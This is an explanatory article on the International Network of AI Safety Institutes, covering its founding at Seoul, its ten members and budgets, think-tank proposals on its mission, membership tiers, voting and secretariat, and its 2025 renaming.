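# Proposals for the mission, membership and structure of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes

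## What was the network when the proposals were written?

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes links government bodies that study and test advanced AI models, so they can compare methods and share some of the work. Ten countries and the European Union agreed on the idea at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The first members, nine countries and the EU, met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

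Between the Seoul and San Francisco meetings, the governments had agreed to build a network but had not settled what it would do, who could join or who would run it. Two think tanks published proposals that autumn. Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington wrote *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), addresses much the same problems.

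### AI safety institutes and the Bletchley summit

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that studies and tests advanced AI models. Most have no regulatory power, so they cannot order a company to change a model or withhold it. In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) identified the features shared by the first three, in the UK, the US and Japan. All three are part of government, rely mainly on technical staff and work only on the safety of the most advanced systems, leaving the rest of AI policy to other agencies. Their main activity is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, for instance whether it would help a user mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon.

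Araujo and colleagues think that being part of government probably helped the institutes negotiate access to leading models, since a company that refuses a voluntary test may face stronger enforcement later. The UK government wrote in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that only governments can run evaluations on national security questions, because those tests require very sensitive knowledge.

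The UK provided the template for AI safety institutes. In April 2023 it announced a taskforce on the most capable AI models, with £100 million of initial funding. On 2 November 2023, the last day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the government made the taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute. In a paper, ministers gave the institute the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. They also stated there that it would not regulate, designate any system as safe or take responsibility for a company's decision to release a model.

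The day before, in London, Vice President Kamala Harris had announced an American institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards. In CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, Michael Frank expected the American institute to turn NIST's existing guidance on AI risk into tests and advice that federal agencies could use, and the British one to work at the research frontier. Seven leading AI companies had promised the British institute pre-deployment access, meaning permission to test their next models before public release.

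At Bletchley, governments also first outlined how they might cooperate. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) describes a session where the leaders of ten countries and the EU met with ten AI companies. The leaders planned to work towards shared testing methods, to explore staff exchanges and, where they safely could, to share evaluation results with other countries in which a model would be deployed. China had signed the summit's general declaration but was not part of this smaller group. The same eleven governments signed the agreement at Seoul six months later, so the core of the network's membership dates from this session.

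Other institutes followed within months. Japan set one up in February 2024, Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre, and the European Commission gave it to its new AI Office. Canada and South Korea announced plans for their own. The institutes first cooperated in pairs. The US signed a memorandum with the UK in April 2024 and opened a technical dialogue with the EU's AI Office, and the UK made arrangements with Canada and France. CSIS treats the network as the logical next step from these bilateral deals.

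### What the signatories agreed at Seoul

The founding document is the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which the leaders of Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US adopted on 21 May 2024. It is about a page long and tentatively worded almost throughout. The signatories affirm that coordination matters and "intend" to make their technical methods compatible. They then list steps that this work "may include": strengthening one another's research and testing, sharing information about models, monitoring harms and safety incidents, exchanging or jointly building evaluations and data sets, setting up shared technical resources, and promoting research security.

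The network appears only in the last paragraph, as a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". Its stated purpose is to speed up the science of AI safety. The text does not set more specific goals or a deadline, give rules for joining or voting, or provide for a chair, a budget or staff.

The UK government described the agreement in firmer terms than the leaders had used. In a press release of the same day, *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*, it said the signatories had "committed" to launching the network and that their cooperation "will include" sharing information about models and their risks. The signed text lists such sharing only among the things cooperation "may include", "as appropriate", so a member that never shared a test result would not break any promise it made at Seoul.

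Gina Raimondo, then US Secretary of Commerce, announced on the same day that the United States would help launch the network and host a meeting near San Francisco later in the year. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* slightly broadened the network to AI safety institutes "and other government-backed scientific offices", which left room for governments that had no institute.

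### The ten initial members

Four months later, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024) named the members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya was new, and Germany and Italy, which had both signed at Seoul, were missing.

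The US departments gave no reason for adding Kenya. Kenya had signed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), a wider text from the summit's second day, but 26 other countries had too, including Nigeria and Rwanda, so the signature explains little. A likelier reason is that the governments wanted to help developing countries build testing capabilities, as they had said at Bletchley. *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*, by the Kenyan public broadcaster KBC, stressed that Kenya was the network's only African member. Kenya sent its special envoy for technology, Philip Thigo.

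Germany and Italy had no seats of their own. CSIS describes them as potential members until the September announcement, when Kenya joined "instead", while Adan and colleagues say the two countries take part only through the EU's seat. Both descriptions can be true. France had its own seat alongside the EU's. It also had at least a candidate institute, an AI evaluation programme that two national research organisations, Inria and LNE, had announced in May. But having an institute cannot have been a requirement for a seat, because Australia and Kenya had none and neither had clearly said whether it would create one.

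CSIS surveyed the members using public documents and private conversations with officials. It found that annual budgets were mostly around $10 million and that the more established institutes typically had 20 to 30 staff, most of them technical experts. The UK had by far the largest budget, about £50 million ($65 million) a year. The EU's AI Office planned to have about 50 people in its safety unit alone. The table combines these findings with those of Araujo and colleagues and of *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a September 2024 survey by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank.

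| Member | Body in autumn 2024 | Known funding |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Safety Institute | about £50 million a year |
| United States | AI Safety Institute, inside NIST | $10 million for 2024/25 |
| European Union | AI Office, with a safety unit | €46.5 million to set up the whole office |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute, inside a government IT agency | unclear |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, at a university | about $37 million, granted in 2022 |
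| Canada | institute announced | C$50 million over five years |
| South Korea | institute announced, at a state-funded research institute | unclear |
| France | evaluation programme of Inria and LNE | unclear |
| Australia | none | none |
| Kenya | none | none |

The UK's £100 million was an initial investment. The government had also promised to keep up the institute's 2024/25 level of funding each year for the rest of the decade, if the need continued. Several accounts instead give £100 million as the total until 2030, which would come to much less than £50 million a year. CSIS lists Canada's C$50 million (about US$36 million) as an exception to the $10 million norm because it did not know the period. Spread over the five years that CFG reports, the sum is C$10 million a year, which is close to the norm. The norm is based on few published annual budgets, since the EU and Singapore figures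 are for setup and three other members had not disclosed clear figures. The American figure might have changed quickly, because the Biden administration had asked Congress for another $47.7 million for the institute and for related work on AI research, standards and testing.

CSIS also listed nine functions an institute might perform. Most members planned to focus on seven of them: technical research on safety, making evaluation tools, testing AI systems, publishing standards and guidelines, informing the public, forming consortia of researchers and other interested parties, and promoting safety guidelines abroad. The other two are encouraging innovation at home and investigating breaches of domestic regulations. The EU is the only member that regulates, through its AI Office, which enforces the AI Act. For this reason, CFG did not consider the office an AI safety institute. More than three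 months after its launch, the office still had no head for its safety unit.

Allen and Adamson saw the overlap in the institutes' functions as a strong basis for cooperation, but this was an overlap between plans. Araujo and colleagues found that only the UK had published significant work on concrete evaluations by the autumn of 2024. The US had detailed plans and had started work on them. Japan had said that its institute would do no research and development and would use what others produced. Two members could therefore both list "testing" as a function even if one was building tests and the other only planned to use them.

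### The two papers

Allen directs the Wadhwani AI Center at CSIS, and Adamson was a research associate there. They finished their report no earlier than 21 October 2024, the date of a letter they cite. They addressed it to the network's members before the San Francisco meeting and the next AI summit, which was due in Paris in February 2025. They wanted the members to turn the Seoul Statement into priorities, deliverables and dates. The report wrongly dates the San Francisco meeting to 21 and 22 November. The US government had announced it for 20 and 21 November, TIME reported that Raimondo spoke there on the Wednesday, 20 November, and the members dated their joint mission statement 21 November.

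Microsoft funded the CSIS report, according to the report's last line. The company belonged to the US institute's consortium of outside organisations and had signed the 21 October letter in which AI developers urged Congress to give the institute a basis in law.

One of the three reasons CSIS gives for why the network matters is that it could help countries agree on definitions and procedures. Governments had not agreed on what counts as a "frontier" model, roughly one at or near the most capable level of its time, or on what steps a proper test involves. The G7's code of conduct calls for "robust" and "trustworthy" AI without defining either word technically. With shared definitions, regulators could measure models on the same scale, and each country could still choose how much safety to require, as countries do with cars and aircraft. Without them, a company might have to prove its product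 safe by ten different metrics in ten jurisdictions, which would be expensive and hinder trade.

The second reason is economies of scale. Ten institutes that divide up the research can avoid each doing the same work. The argument is plausible for bodies with 20 or 30 staff, but Allen and Adamson also warn that collaboration itself takes staff time and perhaps money, and they don't estimate whether the savings would be larger.

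The third is American leadership, an argument aimed at the US government. The EU's AI Office had until 2 May 2025 to produce codes of practice for developers of models above a threshold of 10^25 computing operations, and almost all of those developers were American. The network would bring US officials together with the people drafting the codes. This gives the United States a good reason to take part, but it gives Japan or Kenya none, and a European official could read the same passage as a warning. The argument also suits the report's funder, as does the case for fewer and more compatible tests. The case for compatibility could still be right, and Adan and colleagues similarly argue that common evaluation procedures would help both governments and companies.

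The rest of the CSIS report consists of nine questions, each with a recommendation. The three on goals cover what the network should work on first, what it should produce and by when. The four on mechanisms cover how members should collaborate, whether they should specialise, whether the AI summits should remain their main venue, and how leadership and voting should work. The two on international strategy cover how the network should relate to bodies such as the G7 and the UN, and whether it should stay closed or admit any country that wants to join.

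Sumaya Nur Adan, Oliver Guest and Renan Araujo wrote the IAPS commentary for the same meeting and organised it around the network's priorities, its structure and ways to promote cooperation. Guest and Araujo had also worked on the study of the first institutes. The commentary went further than CSIS in describing how little structure the network had. Adan and colleagues thought the network was still a gathering of separate bodies rather than a single organisation. It had no formal procedure for deciding who was eligible or for making decisions, and no secretariat with permanent staff to organise meetings, keep records and pass information between members. The UK and US institutes did those jobs at their own governments' expense, sometimes with help from other agencies such as the US State Department. Adan and colleagues saw some advantage in this, because members could still choose almost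 any structure. They also thought a more formal structure would make members feel more responsible for improving the network.

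## What should the network be for, and what did it take on?

Both papers assumed that the institutes would have too few people to do everything in the Seoul Statement. CSIS advised the members to do a few projects well, choosing ones they could finish soon in areas where their functions and skills overlapped most. Legal limits might also restrict some of the cooperation proposed at Seoul, such as sharing sensitive information about models.

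CSIS wanted the network to start with a research agenda that set the scope of its technical work and guidance. In the medium term, CSIS said, members should develop a common approach to testing, starting with shared definitions of terms such as "red teaming" (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). Joint evaluation tools could come later. CSIS also recommended an early public statement of the network's mission, scope, ways of working and relation to other international bodies, perhaps with a full list of the risks that members would test for. It proposed presenting the research agenda at the San Francisco meeting and using the Paris summit, less than three months later, as the second deadline.

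This advice gives an order of work but doesn't help much in choosing between topics. Adan and colleagues offered three criteria for that choice. A topic should be urgent and important for AI safety, particularly for what governments can do about it. It should suit the institutes' technical skills and their focus on safety. And the institutes should be able to achieve more on it together than separately. Adan and colleagues thought evaluations, standards and information sharing met these criteria best.

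Adan and colleagues' main example of a standard was the company safety framework, a developer's published plan for reducing severe risks, for example by saying which safeguards it will add once a model reaches a certain level of capability. A group of AI companies had promised at Seoul to publish frameworks by the Paris summit, and they knew of three that had: Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

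The example does well on all three criteria. It was urgent because companies were about to write their frameworks with little agreement on what one should contain. The institutes had the skills to test how far a safeguard reduces a particular risk, and to work out how outsiders could check that a company was keeping its promises. Collaboration would help because governments might later base policy on the frameworks, and a shared idea of what makes a good framework would keep their rules from diverging. But the companies' deadline came so soon after the network's first meeting that the institutes could realistically have influenced only later versions.

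For these frameworks, Adan and colleagues would have left others to decide how much risk from AI development is acceptable. They considered this more a normative decision than an empirical one. An institute can measure how often a safeguard stops a model from helping with a cyberattack, but the measurement can't settle how many failures a country should tolerate in return for the model's benefits. The network would find it hard to avoid such decisions, though. Elsewhere in the commentary, they hope that collaboration will produce shared expectations about "appropriate safety thresholds", and choosing a threshold means deciding how much risk is too much. The network could partly avoid this by comparing the thresholds that companies and governments use without endorsing any of them.

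### Relations with the G7, OECD, UN and ISO

Both papers raised the concern that the network would duplicate the work of existing bodies. CSIS thought the network's advantage was its technical staff, since diplomats run many of the other initiatives. Under the G7's code of conduct, for example, developers should identify, evaluate and mitigate risks, but the code includes little guidance on how. The G7 had asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) to help add the detail, and CSIS argued that the network's testing tools would help.

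Adan and colleagues similarly distinguished the network from other forums by its focus on implementation and on the most advanced systems. They thought the network could give the UN speed and expertise, for instance by contributing to its planned scientific panel on AI, and the UN could give the network legitimacy and wider participation. They didn't want the network to set standards itself, but thought agreement among the institutes could feed into the slower formal process at bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

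### What the members took on in San Francisco

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) named four priorities in its mission statement of 21 November:

- **Research:** advance research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, and share the most relevant results.
- **Testing:** build common best practices, possibly through joint tests.
- **Guidance:** facilitate shared approaches to matters such as interpreting test results.
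- **Inclusion:** share information and technical tools with countries at all levels of development.

The first three priorities are close to what both papers had proposed. The fourth, inclusion, differs because the papers had discussed developing countries mainly as a question of membership. All four are qualified by "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", much like the promises in the Seoul Statement. The members only partly met CSIS's request for a public statement, since they listed no specific risks to test for and did not explain how the network would relate to the G7, the OECD or the UN. They also left out company safety frameworks.

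The meeting itself had three topics: testing, risk assessment and synthetic content, meaning text, images, audio or video that AI has generated. For the second of these, according to the European Commission, its AI Office worked with the UK on a common text. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024) gives six properties of a sound assessment:

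- **Actionable:** it can directly inform decisions about safeguards, for example because the assessor has set a tolerance level in advance.
- **Transparent:** its methods and results are as open as safety, privacy and commercial interests allow.
- **Comprehensive:** it uses several methods and connects a model's capabilities to harms in the real world.
- **Multistakeholder:** it takes in views from industry, civil society, academia and government.
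- **Iterative:** assessors repeat it at intervals, both before and after a model's release.
- **Reproducible:** outside evaluators can repeat the work and check it.

These six properties describe a good process, so two institutes could satisfy all of them and still disagree about whether a model is safe enough to release. The members accepted this and kept the freedom to make their own trade-offs between risk and benefit, close to the division Adan and colleagues had recommended. The first property also follows the logic of a company safety framework, where a given level of risk triggers a given measure.

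### The synthetic-content agenda and its funding

Neither paper had made synthetic content a priority. CSIS mentioned deepfakes once, as an example of a risk, and the IAPS commentary listed tools for tracing the origin of digital content among possible standards topics taken from NIST. The subject probably came from the American hosts. NIST's *Frontier Research on Mitigating Risks from Synthetic Content* described it as a priority of the US institute and cited President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Synthetic content meets the IAPS criteria fairly well, since fraud and sexual images of children were already causing harm and the content crosses borders easily. It is less specific to the most advanced models, which were the institutes' speciality.

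The US government announced "more than $11 million" for research on the subject. The pledges, as NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch* lists them, add up to $11.27 million:

| Funder | Amount counted | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| USAID, the US foreign aid agency | $3.8 million | one fiscal year; safe AI in partner countries, including research on synthetic content |
| Knight Foundation | $3 million | research in line with the agenda |
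| South Korea | $1.8 million | the same sum every year for four years |
| Australia's national science agency | $1.42 million | A$2.2 million a year |
| AI Safety Fund, backed by AI developers and philanthropies | $1 million | safeguards in AI models and systems |
| Omidyar Network | $0.25 million | funding for 2025 |

The total includes only one year of South Korea's pledge. With all four years it would be $16.67 million. The total also counts all of USAID's $3.8 million, although USAID had promised that money for a wider programme of AI projects abroad and did not specify how much would go to synthetic content. The Trump administration froze most foreign aid in January 2025 and closed USAID that July, before the fiscal year ended, so it is doubtful that much of the money reached researchers. Without it, the first-year total falls to about $7.5 million.

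Australia and Canada led the work on the final agenda, dated 14 July 2025 in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Research agenda on risks from synthetic content* (2025). The agenda covers four areas: safeguards that stop models from producing harmful content, the reliability of existing methods for showing where content came from, the spread of synthetic content and its effect on public trust, and new methods. One open problem is how to design watermarks, or hidden marks, that remain in a text after translation into another language.

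The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Research Agenda on Risks from Synthetic Content* does not bind the network's members. It names nine supporters, but not the United States, which had hosted the meeting that launched the work. It gives no reason for the absence. President Trump had revoked the 2023 executive order on his first day in office, so the US government no longer had a mandate to work on synthetic content.

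### Should the network have put safety first?

Some critics wanted the network to have a more political purpose. *A Recommendation for the First Meeting of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), from the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, urged it to "reclaim safety as the focus of international conversations on AI". Safety had been the subject of the Bletchley summit, but it shared the agenda with innovation and inclusivity in Seoul and would be one of five topics in Paris. The Center wanted the institutes to use their evidence and their access to leaders to reverse this decline. Otherwise, it argued, the least careful country would expose every other country to the risks it allowed.

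CSIS had seen the same trend but drawn nearly the opposite conclusion. It thought the broader summits might be a better place to replace "doom and gloom" with the message that safety promotes trust, adoption and innovation, which would appeal more to politicians.

Will LaRivee of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, gave a different reason for caution. In *AI safety concerns transcend borders*, LaRivee (2024) argued that the network should protect its independence by staying out of contentious policy debates and advising governments and standards bodies on technical matters. This is a fair reply to the Center, because the institutes belong to their governments and could lose money or staff if they campaigned against their leaders' priorities. But a technical mandate doesn't stop governments from changing the purpose of the technical work.

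New America's *To Ensure a Responsible AI Future, We Need Global Cooperation* (2024) objected to relying on technical experts alone. The think tank thought cooperation between states would also need civil society, universities, policymakers and business, and planned dialogues among them alongside the network. It loosely modelled these dialogues on the Pugwash Conferences, which began in 1957 when 22 scientists from ten countries met to discuss how to limit nuclear risks.

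The network had already conceded part of this. Its risk-assessment statement asked technical experts to work with social scientists and consider the people AI might affect, and academics and civil society leaders attended the San Francisco meeting. Pugwash is also an awkward precedent for New America's argument, since it started with a small group of scientists and broadened later. That history fits a narrow network with wider discussions around it, which is roughly what New America and LaRivee proposed.

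### The renaming of December 2025

Two of the most important members dropped "safety" from their names before the network did. In February 2025 the UK government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute (still AISI) and said the institute would focus on risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. In June the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told it to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry write voluntary standards.

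The network then dropped "safety" from its name at its San Diego meeting in early December. The UK government said in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the new name reflected the group's "long-term priorities" and the pace of AI development. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, also described a new focus on the science behind evaluations. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, described the change as the latest in a series of renamings.

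There is good evidence that the network's purpose changed along with its name. The British press release uses the word "safety" only in the network's old name and never uses the word "risk". The minister spoke of trust and of unlocking AI's benefits, which is the message CSIS had recommended. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states more bluntly that CAISI takes part to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

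The members' technical discussions moved in the same direction. In 2024 they agreed that a risk assessment should connect a model's capabilities to real harms. After San Diego, UK AISI listed as an open question whether evaluators should use "risk models", meaning theories of how what they measure could lead to harm. The two positions are compatible, because some evaluations only measure performance. Still, a network devoted to safety would have more reason to treat the need for a link to harm as settled.

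This was arguably not a retreat, because testing had always been the institutes' main activity and the new name describes much of what they already did. The change was also uneven, as the Canadian and Singaporean institutes still had "safety" in their names in mid-2026. Some members also continued to work on severe risks outside the network. The UK Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), for example, promises closer sharing of information on "frontier AI risks and capabilities" between the two countries. But the network's own public purpose had become narrower than the one it adopted in San Francisco.

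### Where and when the members met

CSIS had suggested meeting about every six months and continuing to use the AI summits for as long as they lasted. The members roughly kept to the six-month interval. After meeting in San Francisco, they planned to bring further joint tests and shared principles on synthetic content to the Paris summit in February 2025. The network's directors met in Vancouver in July 2025, where the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025) recorded representatives of every member except Kenya. The members met in San Diego in December 2025, planned another meeting at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, and met in Seoul in July 2026. Even if the two summits are not counted, the gaps between meetings were about eight, five and seven months.

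The second part of the advice was less successful. The Vancouver and Seoul meetings took place beside the International Conference on Machine Learning, and the San Diego one beside NeurIPS, another of the largest AI research conferences. The UK government said that the San Diego venue allowed deeper exchanges with academics and industry. It also suited the technical identity that Adan and colleagues had wanted. The drawback is less visibility, since heads of government, whom the Center for AI Policy had hoped the institutes would persuade, do not attend machine-learning conferences.

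In Seoul the members marked the completion of their first best-practice document. The next subject, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), is further guidance on evaluation, especially of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The members do not appear to have met again or adopted a new mandate between the Seoul meeting and early December 2026. NeurIPS's *Australasian AI Research Gatherings* (2026) gives 6 to 12 December as the dates of that year's conference in Sydney. This was an obvious occasion to meet, since Australia is a member, but the network does not seem to have announced a meeting there.

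## Who should belong to the network, and who should run it?

The US government called the ten members "initial", which suggested that more would join. Both papers favoured adding members, mainly because a model released in one country can do harm in any other. CSIS added that developing countries might notice risks that the existing members and their companies had missed. Adan and colleagues pointed out that several countries with advanced AI industries were still not members, above all China but also the United Arab Emirates.

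Both also worried that adding members would dilute the network. Ten members can agree on a text more easily than forty, and a newcomer without technical staff takes up the others' time. Adan and colleagues worried about security too, because members might share sensitive material with a government whose computer systems were easier to break into.

### An entry test or three tiers

CSIS wanted the network to be open to any country that could show it had something to contribute. An applicant might have to prove a minimum level of expertise and capacity. Countries that fell short could still work with the network through partnerships with bodies they already belonged to, such as the OECD, the G20 or the Global Partnership on AI. CSIS insisted that it did not want an elite club. But it did not suggest where to set the minimum or who would judge applications, and applicants and members would probably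 disagree about both.

Adan and colleagues proposed tiered membership, in which classes of members have different rights and duties. They cited the World Trade Organization and the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body against money laundering, as precedents. Their scheme has three tiers:

| Tier | Entry test | Rights | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | a country with an established AI safety institute or an equivalent national body | full vote, leadership of working groups, access to all shared resources | take part in all activities, lead working groups, help run the network, for example by hosting meetings |
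| Associate | a country with some focus on AI safety whose government work is at an early stage | place in working groups, access to some resources, presence at some decisions without a vote | contribute to working groups, share relevant information |
| Observer | other countries, international organisations, universities and companies with relevant expertise | place in particular working groups or projects, access to some resources | give expert advice, support public engagement |

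Core members would also need strong cybersecurity, since they could see everything the network shared. A country with a large safety programme could still be made an associate if its security was weak, or if geopolitical concerns made the core members unwilling to work closely with it. The tiers therefore take account of trust as well as ability, unlike the CSIS test, which covers only ability.

The scheme's obvious drawback is resentment. Adan and colleagues accepted that a country or company might expect a higher status than it got. They also warned that too many observers could make the network unwieldy or widen its scope. Another risk is that governments would set up institutes just to qualify for a vote, which would waste money and scarce experts. Adan and colleagues suggested that many countries could share a regional institute, as the EU's AI Office represents 27 countries.

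### Three test cases: Kenya, China and an AI company

The CSIS test applied only to prospective members, so Kenya would have remained a member despite having no institute. If Kenya had been an applicant, it would probably have failed the test. CSIS expected Kenya to contribute in more specialised ways while the mature institutes did more of the work.

Under the IAPS scheme, Kenya and Australia would have qualified as associates at best, losing the equal standing they had just received. Demoting Kenya, the only African member, would also have clashed with the priority on inclusion that the members adopted in San Francisco. The network could have avoided this by giving all ten members core status from the start, but it would then have been holding newcomers to a standard that Kenya and Australia could not meet.

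China is a harder case for CSIS, which did not discuss it. China had no official national institute at the time, but it had the technical capacity. Adan and colleagues named the Shanghai AI Lab, which had built a widely used evaluation platform and a set of safety tests covering biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and the China Academy for Information and Communications Technology, which runs its own evaluations. A test of ability alone would probably admit China. If China then contributed heavily, it would have a large say under CSIS's principle that members should have influence in proportion to their contributions. CSIS wanted the network to extend American leadership, so it would have needed a political condition that its report does not contain.

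Adan and colleagues suggested that China's government could join as an associate instead of a core member. It would then cooperate where interests overlapped, and the core members would not have to engage with it on subjects such as human rights. The Bletchley summit had similarly included China in only some of its meetings.

The other option was to leave out the Chinese government and admit institutions or individuals as observers. Besides the two organisations above, the candidates included a governance institute at Tsinghua University and individual scholars, such as the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the policy researcher Xue Lan. Washington would find this easier to accept. But some candidates have close ties to the Chinese state, because the academy belongs to a government ministry and the Shanghai lab has government backing. Individual scholars would be further from the state, but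 they could not make commitments on China's behalf.

The network took up neither option publicly. The decision was partly China's, since it attended the Seoul summit but did not join the pledge on institutes and a network, according to *The Paris Summit*, from the Brussels think tank EPC. American politics would have made an invitation difficult anyway. TIME reported that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, told the San Francisco meeting in a recorded speech that the Chinese Communist Party must not "write the rules of the road". Scientists from governments outside the network attended the meeting, but the American hosts did not name the countries in their announcement.

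In February 2025 China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as the country's self-declared counterpart to the AI safety institutes. This strengthened China's case for core membership under the IAPS entry test, although the core members could still have limited it to associate membership for geopolitical reasons.

By July 2026 China had also established the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation in Shanghai, with 29 participating countries, according to The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026). There is no clear evidence that China did so because it was outside the network. The organisation is meant for cooperation on AI governance in general, a much wider subject than testing.

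An AI company could not join under the CSIS rule, which covers only countries. Adan and colleagues would have admitted companies as observers, because much of the expertise on evaluations is in industry. They knew that critics already considered the institutes too close to the companies they test, so they suggested several safeguards:

- **Choice of subject:** the network would invite companies only to working groups that need their expertise and where the risk of undue influence is low. A group on the network's priorities might exclude them.
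- **Limits on participation:** companies might attend only some meetings, or contribute mainly through formal consultations that outsiders can follow.
- **A condition of entry:** a company would at least have to comply with the voluntary safety commitments that AI developers had made at the White House and in Seoul.

The first two safeguards are fairly easy to apply, but the condition of entry would require someone to check whether each company was keeping its commitments, and the network had no staff to do so. Adan and colleagues hoped the condition would also give companies a reason to make and keep these commitments. That incentive seems weak for the largest developers, which already worked directly with the British and American institutes and would gain little from observer status.

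In practice, companies have attended the network's meetings as guests. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, spoke on a panel in San Francisco, and industry representatives attended the meetings in San Diego in 2025 and Seoul in 2026. This resembles observer status without the formal safeguards. The members do not appear to have published any rules on which discussions companies may join.

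### Membership since the launch

The network has not grown since its launch. NIST listed the ten members as equals when it announced the launch. Australia's Department of Industry called the same ten "founding members" in *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*, which mentions the network's second meeting, in Paris in February 2025. UK AISI published a list of the same ten on 23 July 2026.

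The members therefore adopted neither scheme, creating no tiers and announcing no test for newcomers. Members are listed as equals but have not always participated equally. Kenya, for example, was absent from the Vancouver meeting.

India is the most obvious candidate. In 2025 IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI programme, was seeking research partners for a new AI safety institute. Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Safety Institute* had argued in December 2024 that the institute could connect developed and developing countries. An established institute would meet the IAPS test for core membership, and India would have a good case under the CSIS test. The network also planned a meeting at India's AI summit. But India was not a member in July 2026, and neither India nor any other government appears to have applied publicly. Without a published procedure, it is hard to tell whether the members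 are keeping others out or whether no other government has asked to join.

### Should members that contribute more have more say?

According to CSIS, the network had no leader before its launch, and by default it made decisions by consensus or let members opt in to each activity. CSIS thought consensus built goodwill but made collective action difficult. It also thought a single permanent leader might seem unfair, and a rotating one might achieve little and put its own interests first during its turn.

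CSIS proposed that, in the long run, members should have a say in proportion to the time, money, expertise and other resources they contribute. It expected this to put the American and British institutes in charge. CSIS wanted the United States to lead, but thought it should earn that position by committing enough resources. The rule would also give other members a reason to invest more.

CSIS gave no formula, so these numbers are only an illustration. Assume that one member spends $65 million a year on its institute, CSIS's figure for the UK, and the other nine spend $10 million each, which is generous to those without an institute. If votes were proportional to these budgets, the largest member would have 42% and each of the others about 6.5%, so the largest would need only two partners to form a majority. With equal votes, every member would have 10%.

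On these figures the United States would have no more say than Kenya. If Congress had granted the extra $47.7 million the Biden administration requested, and all of it had gone to the American institute, the US share would have risen to about 28% and the British share would have fallen to 32%. Together the two could then have outvoted the other eight. Gaining influence through higher funding is roughly what CSIS meant by earning leadership.

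Budgets are a poor measure of contribution, though, because most of the money pays for work at home. An institute could spend $65 million and share little with the network. Expertise and staff time are closer to what CSIS had in mind, but they are harder to measure, and the members would have to agree on who measures them. A rule based on resources would also give the least influence to the countries that the network had promised to include.

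Adan and colleagues proposed that every core member have full voting rights and that money not affect its vote. A country's capacity would affect its tier and its place in the secretariat. They did not specify whether decisions would need a simple majority or unanimity.

If members can opt out of anything they dislike, voting weights matter less, and the members that call meetings, set the agenda and write first drafts probably have more influence than those with the most votes.

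### Models for a secretariat

Adan and colleagues proposed a small secretariat, whereas the CSIS report does not propose one. Countries with the most developed institutes, probably the UK and the US at first, would hold permanent seats. One to three other core members would join them for limited periods, and associates and observers could give input. The secretariat would organise cooperation and be the point of contact for other international bodies, without becoming a centre of power itself.

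With one rotating seat, the UK and the US would hold two of the three seats. With three, they would hold two of five and would need another member's support to win a vote. Adan and colleagues expected more of the seats to rotate as other institutes matured.

To fund a secretariat, Adan and colleagues suggested voluntary contributions in the short term and perhaps later a formula based on factors such as the size of each economy. The United States would pay the most under such a formula, so on CSIS's principle it would also have the largest say.

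The Future Society, a non-profit organisation that works on AI governance, compared three other models shortly before the San Francisco meeting. *Safer together*, a summary of its work on the OECD's AI policy site, gives their benefits and drawbacks:

| Model | Benefits | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation among the members, as in the G7 | members share the work, and no country dominates | priorities shift with each host, and knowledge gets lost in the handovers |
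| One permanent host country, as with the World Bank | stable leadership and long-term planning | other members may see the host as biased |
| A home in the UN or the OECD | legitimacy, links to countries without institutes, legal immunity, established ways to share costs | slow procedures, less attention to the most advanced models, harder cooperation with companies |

Adan and colleagues mentioned the same three as options for later. They suggested that a single host could be the British institute, which had the most resources, or the American one, which was closest to the leading companies.

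The Future Society would have given the secretariat more to do. The possible tasks it listed include managing the admission of members, drafting terms of reference, raising funds and representing the network abroad. A secretariat with those powers could shape the network considerably, so its location would matter more than it would for the small office Adan and colleagues described.

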